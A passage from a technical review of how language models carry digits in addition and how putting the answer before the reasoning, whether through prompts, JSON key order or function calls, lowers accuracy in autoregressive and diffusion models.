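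Accuracy tests suggest that models use different methods for plain and reversed answers. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), models with index hints were tested on carry chains longer than any in their training data. Those that wrote reversed answers usually succeeded if they had trained on long enough sums, while those that wrote plain answers did not generalise at all. This fits the fact that a model must compute more before writing the first digit of a plain answer.

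No study appears to have compared the circuits of models that differ only in whether they were trained on the plain or reversed format. Zhao and colleagues trained models on the same sums in both formats, but they examined the models' errors and predictions, not their circuits. The effect of reversal on the learned algorithm has therefore only been inferred from separate experiments, which differ in model depth, positional encoding and training data as well as digit order.

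| Task and format | Algorithm found | Main evidence | Failures to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit addition, plain, one layer | Each digit from its own column and the next two to the right | Ablation | Carries that cross two or more columns | Quirke and Barez |
| Addition, plain with a sign first, two layers | Resolves the whole carry chain before the first digit | Ablation and patching | Very few up to 13 digits, more in longer sums | Quirke and colleagues |
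| Three-digit addition, all digits at once or plain, two layers | Adds the columns, decides where to carry, then adds the 1 | Ablation | Numbers longer than those in training | Kruthoff |
| Addition, reversed with coupled positions, one layer | Adds one column and infers the carry from the last digit written | Attention patterns only | A wrong digit may cause a wrong carry in the next column | Cho and colleagues |
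| Four-digit multiplication, reversed, two layers | Stores products of digit pairs and collects them for each answer digit | Changed inputs, probes and attention patterns | Wrong middle digits if training provides no intermediate results | Bai and colleagues |

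## Predicting the arithmetic errors of pretrained models

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic mostly from ordinary text, in which people write numbers in the plain format. Researchers cannot yet trace every step of a calculation in a model with billions of parameters, but they can propose a shortcut that a model might use, work out which sums it would get wrong, and test models on those sums.

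### A rule that looks one column ahead

Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models work out each digit from its own column and the next column to the right, and ignore everything further right. Let tᵢ be the sum of the digits in column i, where column 0 is the units. When a model adds k numbers, the largest carry that the rule considers is c_max = ⌊9k / 10⌋. It estimates the carry into column i as one of two values:

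cᵢ = ⌊tᵢ₋₁ / 10⌋ or ⌊(tᵢ₋₁ + c_max) / 10⌋

If the two differ, the rule picks one at random. It then writes the digit (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10.

For two numbers, c_max is 1. In 147 + 293 = 440, the tens digits sum to 13, or 14 with a carry from the units. Both give a carry of 1, so the rule correctly gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for the hundreds digit. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits sum to 9, or 10 with a carry. These give different carries, so the rule gives 3 or 4 with equal probability. With two numbers, the rule is ambiguous only when the digits in the next column sum to 9.

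The researchers tested three models from 2023 and 2024. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write one digit per token, while Llama-3-8B writes a three-digit number as a single token. The researchers trained linear probes to read the digits of a three-digit answer from the activations each model uses to predict the start of that answer. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes read the first digit accurately, but at every layer they got fewer than 24 per cent of the units digits right. The tens digit was notably easier to read than the units digit. In Llama, the probes could read all three digits, as expected, because the model writes them together.

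Baeumel and colleagues conclude that Mistral and Gemma do not use the units when they generate the first digit. The probes alone are weak evidence for this, because the units affect the first digit only through whether they produce a carry, and a model could represent the carry without representing the units digit of the answer.

Accuracy on five sets of 100 sums gives better evidence. Each set covers a different way in which a carry can reach the hundreds or fail to:

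| Carries in the sum | Example | Accuracy expected from the rule | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the tens digits do not sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| From the units, stopping at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| From the units, through the tens to the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| From the tens to the hundreds | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
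| None, but the tens digits sum to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

The percentages are for the first digit of the answer. Nearly all the errors are in the two sets where the tens digits sum to 9, as the rule predicts. The results also rule out the simpler shortcut of always assuming no carry in those sets, which would get every sum in the last set right and every sum in the third set wrong. But both models did clearly better than if they had guessed at random whether there was a carry, so they must have used some information from the units digits.

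The rule may also explain why the number of carries is a poor guide to difficulty. In 777 + 777, every column produces a carry, but a lookahead of one column is enough to predict each one. Singh and Strouse found no clear relation between the number of carries and accuracy in their tests of GPT-3.5.

Llama got at least 99 per cent of first digits right in all five sets, so the researchers gave it six-digit sums, whose answers it writes as two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the last digit of the first token depends on a carry that passes from the tens through the hundreds. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in sums of this kind, but not in sums where the hundreds digits alone produced the carry. The researchers did not test Llama on six-digit sums whose hundreds digits add up to 9 with no carry from the tens, so it may have been guessing at random or assuming there was no carry.

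### How well the rule predicts accuracy

For two numbers, a column sum can take 19 values, from 0 to 18, and the rule yields a guess for only one of them, 9. Baeumel and colleagues therefore predicted that the rule would get (18 + 0.5) / 19 = 97.4 per cent of first digits right, and reported that this almost exactly matched the models' accuracy. Their calculation gives every column sum the same weight, but one in ten random pairs of digits sums to 9, so the rule's expected accuracy on random addition problems is 95 per cent.

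The same correction applies to longer additions. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits sum to 28. The carry from the units can be anything from 0 to 3, so the rule must guess whether to carry 2 or 3, and it writes 8 or 9 as the first digit. The nine ambiguous column sums, out of 37 possible, are 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29. The last digit of a random column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the rule guesses when it is 7, 8 or 9, which is 30 per cent of the time. The expected accuracy is therefore 85 per cent, rather than the 87.8 per cent that comes from counting all 37 sums equally. For k numbers, up to ten, the corrected accuracy is 1 − (k − 1) / 20.

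The next table compares both predictions with first-digit accuracy on 5,000 sums of each kind, when the prompt included one worked example.

| Numbers added | Equal weights | Random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 92.9% | 90% | 93.8% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 81.4% | 90.7% |

The corrected prediction for two numbers no longer closely matches the models' scores. Chance variation over 5,000 sums is only about 0.3 percentage points, so both models were clearly more accurate than the rule predicts. Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper limit on first-digit accuracy, but five of the six scores in the table exceed the corrected limit. This agrees with the carry datasets, where the models did better than guessing. Without a worked example, Gemma scored 97.1 per cent on two-number sums and Mistral scored 94.6 per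 cent. Mistral's is the only two-number score close to the corrected figure.

The rule also explains only part of the difficulty of adding many numbers. No carry enters the units column, so its digit needs no lookahead. Yet when adding four numbers after seeing a worked example, Mistral got only 65.7 per cent of units digits right and Gemma 72.8 per cent. These models often failed to add the four digits in a column even when there was no carry to account for.

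The rule predicts well in which cases models will get the first digit of a two-number sum wrong, but not how often they will. Baeumel and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and left open whether larger ones look further ahead.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Another possibility is that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and make mistakes when it is close to a threshold. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, developed this account from Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define the carry potential of a column as:

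Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the correct carry. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model computes Φ plus random noise and then rounds down. Errors should therefore be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, and the measured error rates followed this pattern.

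In the model's last layer, activations for the same column sum formed a continuous path from one answer digit to the next as Φ increased. Most wrong answers were in the sparse regions between digits. Probes could often decode both the correct digit and the model's wrong one from the same activations. Wen and colleagues improved accuracy by checking whether the decoded column sum and carry potential were consistent with the model's digit.

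The lookahead rule and the noisy estimate lead to different predictions for some simple sums. In 150 + 250 = 400, the tens digits sum to 10, so a lookahead of one column is enough, but Φ is 1.00 and a little noise could remove the carry. In 149 + 249 = 398, the tens digits sum to 8, so one column is again enough, but Φ is 0.98 and a little noise could add a carry. If Baeumel and colleagues sampled digits evenly, about a fifth of the sums in their second set have tens digits that sum to 8, and about a fifth of those in the fourth set have tens digits that sum to 10. A noisy estimate should cause errors in many of these, but Mistral made none and Gemma at most two. For those two models on three-digit sums, the lookahead rule fits better. Qwen3-4B may use a different method, and its task was much longer.

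Bie and colleagues found related errors in the addition tests described earlier, which asked larger models from 2024 and 2025 to "write just the answer". They define a close carry error as a first wrong digit that is 1 too high when the next column totals 9, or 1 too low when it totals 10. These totals include any incoming carry, so they correspond exactly to values of Φ between 0.9 and 1.1. The category therefore includes every sum that the lookahead rule gets wrong, but also sums like the two above, so it cannot be used to tell the two accounts apart.

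Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the numbers. Together, the two types accounted for 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Errors on close carries seemed largely independent of one another. If a model makes a mistake on each close carry with probability p, it correctly answers a sum containing n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 15 close carries would reduce accuracy to 86 per cent. Bie and colleagues compared this formula with the position of the first error in sums with exactly 15 close carries. The formula fitted Gemma 3 27B best, while several other models made fewer errors on the last close carry than it predicted.

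### Parallel paths, heuristics and digit circuits

Different internal methods can produce the same pattern of errors. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku traced how the model added 36 and 59. On one path, the model combined "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". On another, it combined a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method never represents the carry as a separate step, but it needs a rough estimate within 5 of the correct total. With a worse estimate, the tens digit would be wrong and the units digit right, much as if the model had missed a carry.

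Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a similar division of labour, in which a model places numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 and adds them on each circle separately. For 6 + 8, the circles with periods 5 and 10 both give 4. Periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit of a sum, so the model needs other information to distinguish 14 from 4. Goodfire steered the model's activations along all the circles at once to test whether it used them.

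*Modular Arithmetic* summarises a 2024 argument by Nikankin and colleagues that models add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. On this view, individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 200 and 290 or one that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and their combined effect favours the right answer.

*Modular Arithmetic*, published in August 2025 by some of the researchers behind the lookahead rule, found more structure among these neurons. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity distinguished the possible additions in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then copied the activity of one column's neurons from one sum into another. For example, copying the activity of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the second answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed as intended in 51 per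 cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, at 15 to 33.5 per cent. The groups of neurons were also large. In Llama 3 8B, together they included an average of 60 per cent of the feed-forward neurons in each layer studied.

These digit circuits apparently do not handle carries. When the researchers copied in units neurons from a sum with a carry, as in the 347 + 415 test described earlier, 572 usually became more likely, with no carry into the tens, rather than 582. The researchers therefore found how models produce separate digits but not how they carry between them, which matters most for predicting errors.

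Results from Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time, provide some support for a short lookahead. In the model's computation of the hundreds digit, researchers found a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank sharply after a few layers, and none for the units. But none of the sums used to find these neurons had carries, so the model may still use the units when they affect the hundreds digit.

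The heuristics and the digit circuits may be the same neurons described in different ways. In a small sample from Llama 3 8B, a neuron that responded to even results was in the units circuit, and one that responded to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit.

### The same sum in figures and in words

A model might use one circuit for 44 + 22 and another for "forty-four plus twenty-two". De Varda, Pandey and colleagues compared these circuits in 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, September 2026). They used 2,000 additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

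For each model and format, they estimated how much each feed-forward unit contributed to the answer the model gave, right or wrong, and treated the top 1 per cent of units as the circuit. They then measured the overlap between each word circuit and the circuit for figures by dividing the number of shared units by the number in either circuit.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for figures |
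|---|---|---|
| Figures | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their units. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. Models with more overlap were more accurate on English words (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish words (0.58), while the correlation for Italian was not statistically significant. Each model was more often correct on problems where it made more use of the circuit for figures. When it barely used this circuit, its answer was almost always wrong, but using the circuit did not guarantee a correct answer.

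A month later, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) reported in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* that five open-weight models use similar circuits for arithmetic written in figures and in words. They used English prompts such as "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is" and the same calculation in words. The circuits for these two tasks overlapped relatively heavily, while merely spelling out the expression used a different circuit. They also kept only the connections in one task's circuit and measured how well the model could still do another task. The circuits for figures and words gave similar results in this test.

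The choice of models is unlikely to explain the different emphasis, because four of the five also appear in the September study. The studies differ more in what they measured and compared. Kisako and colleagues studied connections rather than units, and compared arithmetic with tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits for figures and words can differ in many parts and still be much more alike than circuits for arithmetic and grammar. Counting shared parts can also understate similarity if a few of them account for most of a circuit's effect on the output.

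Difficulty may matter too. In the October study, Llama-3.1-8B got 96.0 per cent of the problems right in figures and 85.2 per cent in words, a much smaller gap than in the September medians. When a model usually fails in one format, its circuit for that format mostly produces wrong answers, which may be why it differs from the circuit for the other format. de Varda and colleagues do not claim to know why overlap and accuracy are correlated, or which algorithm the shared units carry out.

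The studies suggest that a model reuses part of its arithmetic circuit when numbers are written differently, and that it reuses less in formats it handles badly. Anthropic found an example of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the feature that adds a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation from the volume number. Replacing it with the feature for two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. None of these studies reversed the digits, so we can't tell from them whether a pretrained model would use the same circuit for 495 and 594.

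### Whether models use the carries they write

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tests whether the carries that a model writes in its working affect its answer, using sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. It examines Olmo-3-7B-Instruct after each of three training stages: fine-tuning on example responses, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

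Probes could read carries from the activations about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but changing those activations did not reliably change the carry. Dalton tested this on 64 pairs of sums in which a different carry should change exactly one answer digit. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer for 1 pair in the earliest version of the model and 8 in the final version. Directly replacing the activations just before the model worked on the column never produced the predicted answer. The carry may be spread across more of the network than the interventions covered.

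The written working had a clearer effect. On problems where the final version finished both kinds of response, asking it for working raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points over asking for the answer alone. The two earlier versions did not gain significantly, although the difference in gain between the first and final versions was not significant either. When the versions read one another's working, all three were most accurate with the final version's, so reinforcement learning had apparently made the working itself more useful.

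Dalton then stopped the model from attending to parts of its working as it continued. Hiding only the step that applied a carry changed the corresponding digit only slightly more often than hiding a random step, probably because the model could recover the carry from the previous step, which had calculated it. Hiding both steps changed the final model's digit significantly more often than hiding a random pair.

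This is evidence that the final model relies on the part of its working that contains the carry. However, hiding both steps also disrupted other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the result does not prove that the model reads the carry as a person would. The analysis also excludes responses that never ended, which were common for the final model on six-digit sums.

### Models that reason or call a calculator

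A calculator removes the need for lookahead. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall significantly as the numbers grew. It usually computed the sum with a short Python script, and the remaining errors occurred when it did not use the tool or miscopied the result.

The errors of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B are a poor guide to how often current models fail. GPT-6.1 Sol's 217 correct answers out of 220, mentioned earlier, included sums of up to 1,000 digits. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 1,000-digit sum has around 200. Getting even one in 1,000 close carries wrong would spoil nearly a fifth of such sums. But a high score on random sums does not show which method the model used. No published study appears to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on the five carry sets with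 reasoning and tools switched off, so it is unknown how far ahead they look when they have to answer at once.

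## Placing the answer before or after the reasoning

An output format that puts the answer before the explanation can make a model answer immediately, as switching off reasoning does, even if nobody intended it. Writers often put the conclusion first for the reader's convenience, and developers often make "answer" the first field of a JSON object.

Let q be the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer. For an autoregressive model, the chain rule gives:

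Reasoning-first: p(r, a | q) = p(r | q) × p(a | q, r)

Answer-first: p(a, r | q) = p(a | q) × p(r | q, a)

When the reasoning comes first, the model can use all its written steps to produce the answer. When the answer comes first, the model has only the question and must finish the whole calculation before the first answer token, as in the pencil problem earlier. In the second formula, the explanation also depends on the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model can justify or contradict it in the explanation but cannot change it.

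### The same questions in both orders

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Yu and colleagues used prompts that differed mainly in whether the heading "Reasoning:" or "Answer:" came first. They ran these prompts on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a new test called ReasonOrderQA. In each of its 1,000 problems, the model has to find three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, most of it filler, and calculate the value of a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. Besides Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaDA-8B-Instruct, they tested Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model built from the weights of an autoregressive one.

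The table gives the approximate loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the answer came first.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | Dream-7B (diffusion, from autoregressive weights) | LLaDA-8B (diffusion from the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67 | 46 | 2 |
| MATH-500 | 22 | 11 | About 0 |
| ReasonOrderQA | 62 | 16 | 12 |

Yu and colleagues call the 67 per cent a relative loss, but it fits their chart only as percentage points. Qwen got about 23 per cent of GSM8K problems right with the answer first, so it must have got about 90 per cent right with the reasoning first, which makes the relative loss nearly three quarters. On ReasonOrderQA, its accuracy fell from 91.8 to 29.4 per cent, a relative loss of 68 per cent. LLaDA's accuracy on the same test fell from 69.0 to 57.3 per cent, a relative loss of 17 per cent, slightly more than the 14 per cent maximum that Yu and colleagues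 report for it.

LLaDA got about 55 per cent of GSM8K problems right whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. Qwen scored far higher with the reasoning first, so LLaDA is the better of the two for such problems only if the answer has to come first.

The loss also occurs in a larger autoregressive model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, tested GPT-4o on reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark and asked for a JSON object with two fields, "reasoning" and "answer". Over three runs, accuracy was 46.67 per cent with "reasoning" first and 33.33 per cent with "answer" first. Castillo's code rejected any response with the fields in the wrong order. The test was small, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap, but a paired comparison on the same questions gave a p-value below 0.01.

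### When software changes the order

A model can give its answer first even when the developer asks for the reasoning first. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared free text with structured output in several models. In one task, Last Letter, the model had to join the last letters of a series of words. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 56.7 per cent right in free text but 1.78 per cent in JSON mode, an API setting that guarantees valid JSON.

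Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode response put "answer" before "reason", although the prompts asked for the reasoning first. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore had to produce the joined string before writing down any of the letters. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 76.6 per cent in free text and 29.87 per cent in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues do not explain why the model reversed the fields.

Google's Gemini models have put the answer before the reasoning because their structured outputs sorted keys alphabetically. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, noticed that Gemini 1.5 Flash did much worse when he supplied a schema through the API than when it answered in free text. His schema listed "reasoning" before "answer", but the responses reversed them. He then sent 100 randomly generated schemas through Google's Python library, and every response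 had its keys in alphabetical order.

Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution" so that it would come after "reasoning" in alphabetical order. The next table compares his results with those of Tam and colleagues for the same model.

| Task | Tam and colleagues, free text | Tam and colleagues, JSON | Castillo, free text | Castillo, JSON with the renamed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.33% | 47.78% | 93.71% | 93.03% |
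| Last Letter | 65.45% | 0.67% | 82.67% | 81.33% |

Castillo also used different prompts, so the new name does not account for the whole improvement. His free-text scores were 4 points higher on GSM8K and 17 points higher on Last Letter, which gives a rough idea of what the prompts contributed, while the JSON scores rose by 45 and 81 points. He also reports that, with his own prompts, reversing the keys lowered scores by at least 10 points on every task. On a third task, tracking objects as people swap them, the model still scored 86.18 per cent with the schema and 97.15 per cent in free text, a gap that something other than key order must have caused.

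Other developers ran into the same problem. In *Output order in structured outputs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer says that Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, had an ordering setting that the AI Studio API lacked. The suggested workaround was to add prefixes that sort in the intended order, as in "a_reasoning" and "b_primary_categories". The forum page for seungduk's (2024) post, *Issue with Key Ordering in Controlled Generation on Gemini 1.5*, links to five related threads, with activity from September 2024 to October 2025. According to the title of the most recent one, the ordering setting had no effect on Gemini 2 Flash when developers called the model through an OpenAI-compatible interface.

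On 5 November 2025, Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced a fix that keeps the keys in the order of the schema. The fix applies to Gemini 2.5 and later models and to the OpenAI-compatible interface. In Google's example, a model that moderates content writes a summary before the field "is_safe", which alphabetical order would have put first.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo failure also comes from an older set-up. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, now mentions JSON mode only for models such as GPT-4 Turbo and earlier, and for new projects it recommends output that follows a schema. But the API will also enforce a bad schema, so if a developer lists "answer" first, the model has to write it first.

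A format can also leave out the reasoning. Many APIs let a model call a function by writing arguments for a piece of software to use. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested GPT-4o-mini on hard competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model got 60 per cent right when it reasoned in free text, but 10 per cent when the API forced it to submit its answer through a function call. In the function call, it wrote only the arguments, with no reasoning before them.

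When Fan made the function call optional, GPT-4o-mini used it in only 8 of 100 responses, and its accuracy returned to 57 per cent. GPT-4o wrote ordinary text alongside the call in 70 of 100 responses and also scored 57 per cent, about the same as in free text. These results suggest that accuracy had dropped because of the lack of room for reasoning, not because of function calling itself. Castillo left function calling out of his Gemini benchmarks because he could not control the order of the fields.

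### Explanations that defend the answer

In 2024, several models answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (Xie, 2024) shows GPT-4o and Llama 3 giving this answer first and then a justification for it. Claude answered correctly when Xie didn't specify an order, but incorrectly when Xie asked for the answer before the reasoning.

Another of Xie's examples shows how a model can adapt its explanation to fit a wrong answer. When asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude answered no before giving its reasoning. It then mentioned, too late to affect the answer, that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986. It argued that he had won it as an individual and not for his country. When Claude reasoned first, it mentioned Soyinka before answering and concluded that Nigeria had won.

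An instruction about style can also reverse the order of the answer and the reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model was right in all 100 trials of a follow-up check when a short prompt told it to work through the situation, task, action and result. When Jo put the same four steps into a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

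The long prompt also included the instruction "Lead with specifics", and Jo blames the failures on instructions that favour putting the conclusion first. In a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the four steps, wrote that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by correctly recommending driving. A program that takes only the first line would get the wrong answer.

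The scored trials support Jo's explanation less well. With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, so the later reasoning did not reveal the mistake either. The wrong opening may have influenced that reasoning, but the long prompt also gave the model a persona and asked for most answers to be 30 to 60 words. Jo tested only one question and did not vary these instructions separately.

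A model may settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning, even when the format puts the reasoning first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks a simple probe can predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model starts to write its reasoning. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer far more than equally large shifts in unrelated directions, so the probe had found information that affects the answer. A reasoning-first format alone is therefore not evidence that the written reasoning led to the answer.

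A correct answer doesn't guarantee a matching explanation. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) describes an example from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. After fine-tuning, LLaVA answered correctly whether it gave the answer before or after the explanation, but its explanations were partly inconsistent with that answer.

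### Tasks where the order matters less

Answering before reasoning should barely reduce accuracy if the model can find the answer in one step. Xie compared the two orders on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. Most differences were small, and neither order was always better.

Reasoning first had its clearest advantage on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points for Claude, 5.5 for Gemini and 5.7 for Llama. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, three of the four models scored 0.8 to 3.4 points higher when they answered first. Asked in one question when to watch out for vampires, Claude said that vampires are not real when it answered first, but when it reasoned first, it analysed vampire stories step by step and chose "at night".

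A model can score about the same in both orders while changing many of its answers. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, Gemini scored 60.4 per cent with the answer first and 62.2 per cent with the reasoning first, but it chose the same option in both orders on only 65.8 per cent of the questions. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, and Xie did not report how often a model changed its answer when the order stayed the same.

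The undated post *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?* on tiny.write.as reports a test where GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions identified the styles of paintings. Swapping the answer and reasoning fields changed accuracy by less than 2 points for every model, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini did slightly better with the answer first. Recognising a style probably takes little step-by-step reasoning.

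In a harder version, the model had to convert the style to a number and then choose a string of that length. GPT-4.1-mini improved from 3.85 to 10.17 per cent when the reasoning came first, but the other three models again changed by less than 2 points. All the scores on this version were so low that it is weak evidence of how order affects tasks with several steps.

The order of answer and reasoning can affect a model's choice even when there is no correct answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested language models as stand-ins for people in an experiment on affordable housing. Asking for the rationale before the choice affected the choices of Gemma 3 12B much more than those of Qwen 2.5 14B or Phi-4 14B. Researchers who use models this way therefore need to report the order with their results.

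Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that turn images and instructions into actions for cars and robots. Models that gave the action first and then explained it did better than models that reasoned first or wrote no reasoning. Written reasoning before the action helped the weaker base models but made no difference to stronger ones or harmed them.

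Reasoning first can also be risky here. When Lin and colleagues replaced a reasoning-first model's reasoning with an incorrect version and left the image unchanged, the model's F1 score on navigation commands fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. The model evidently followed the text even when the image pointed to a different action.

The models differed in their training as well as in the order of their output. A model trained to reason first learns to choose an action after reading correct reasoning, but in use it has to rely on its own reasoning. A model trained to act first learns to choose directly from the image, and still learns from the explanations that follow. The results therefore support training such models to give the action first, but they don't show that swapping the order in the prompt would improve a model trained to reason first.

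### Models that reason before the visible output

Many recent models write hidden reasoning before their visible response. Such a model can already read that reasoning when it fills in the "answer" field, so whether the visible explanation comes before or after the answer should matter much less. This prediction follows from how the models generate text, but no published study appears to have tested it directly by swapping the two fields in a reasoning model.

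*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was less affected by output format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared formats and did not vary the position of the answer.

*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) describes a classification task in which the label definitions appeared only in the schema. Adding a reasoning field before the label considerably improved the scores of models that had made poor use of those definitions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored at or near 100 per cent without the field, whether or not their own reasoning was switched on, so the task was too easy to show any effect of the field on them.

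Developers should also check that the hidden reasoning takes place. Jo's car-wash trials set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's API, setting the temperature also switched off extended thinking, the model's hidden reasoning. A developer who adjusts the temperature could therefore make the model sensitive to field order without noticing.

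### Separating position from order of computation

Masked diffusion language models can fill in positions in any order. At each step, LLaDA, one such model, predicts a token for every masked position. It normally keeps the predictions it is most confident in, wherever they are in the text, and masks the rest again. An answer placed before the reasoning can therefore be among the last tokens it fills in.

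Yu and colleagues measured when this happened on ReasonOrderQA, with a canvas of 256 positions and one token fixed per step. They then made the same network fix its tokens strictly from left to right. The table shows the average step by which the whole answer was in place.

| Formula | Most confident first | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| X + Y − Z | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 63.1 | 11.9 |
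| (X − Y × Z) × W | 203.1 | 13.4 |

The text had the same layout in both conditions, with the answer at the top. When LLaDA could choose the order in which it filled in the text, its confidence in the answer fell as the formulas became harder, so it filled in the answer later. Its average confidence was about 0.99 for the easiest formula and 0.55 for the hardest.

The freedom to delay the answer also improved accuracy, though by less than the step counts might suggest:

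| Model and order of generation | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, most confident first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |

Making LLaDA work from left to right added about 5 points to its accuracy loss, which was still far smaller than Qwen's. Even in this condition, LLaDA differs from an autoregressive model because it makes predictions for the reasoning positions before it fixes the answer. It may be able to use those positions as working space. The difference in training may also contribute to the gap between LLaDA and Qwen. The experiment supports the idea that a forced order harms accuracy, but that order explains only some of the gap.

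LLaDA often answered late and was still wrong. It solved only 1 of the 109 problems with the hardest formula, even though it usually left the answer until about step 203. Better evidence that later answers are more accurate comes from (X + Y) × Z, where accuracy rose from about 25 per cent at step 20 to about 35 per cent by the end.

Yu and colleagues found that the effect weakened when the answer seemed about as easy as the steps leading up to it. For X + Y − Z, LLaDA's confidence did not clearly separate the answer from the hidden numbers it had to find, and accuracy stopped improving at about 55 per cent after step 20. They also found a weaker effect with a long canvas. LLaDA's internal predictions contained nearly all the hidden numbers within 4 to 11 steps with 64 positions, but this took 20 to 87 steps with 256 positions, and accuracy was lower.

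Dream's losses show that a diffusion model can still depend on the order of the text. Yu and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this dependence from the autoregressive model it came from. They tested only one model of each kind, so they could not separate this cause from other differences in training.

### Answers that diffusion models fix too early

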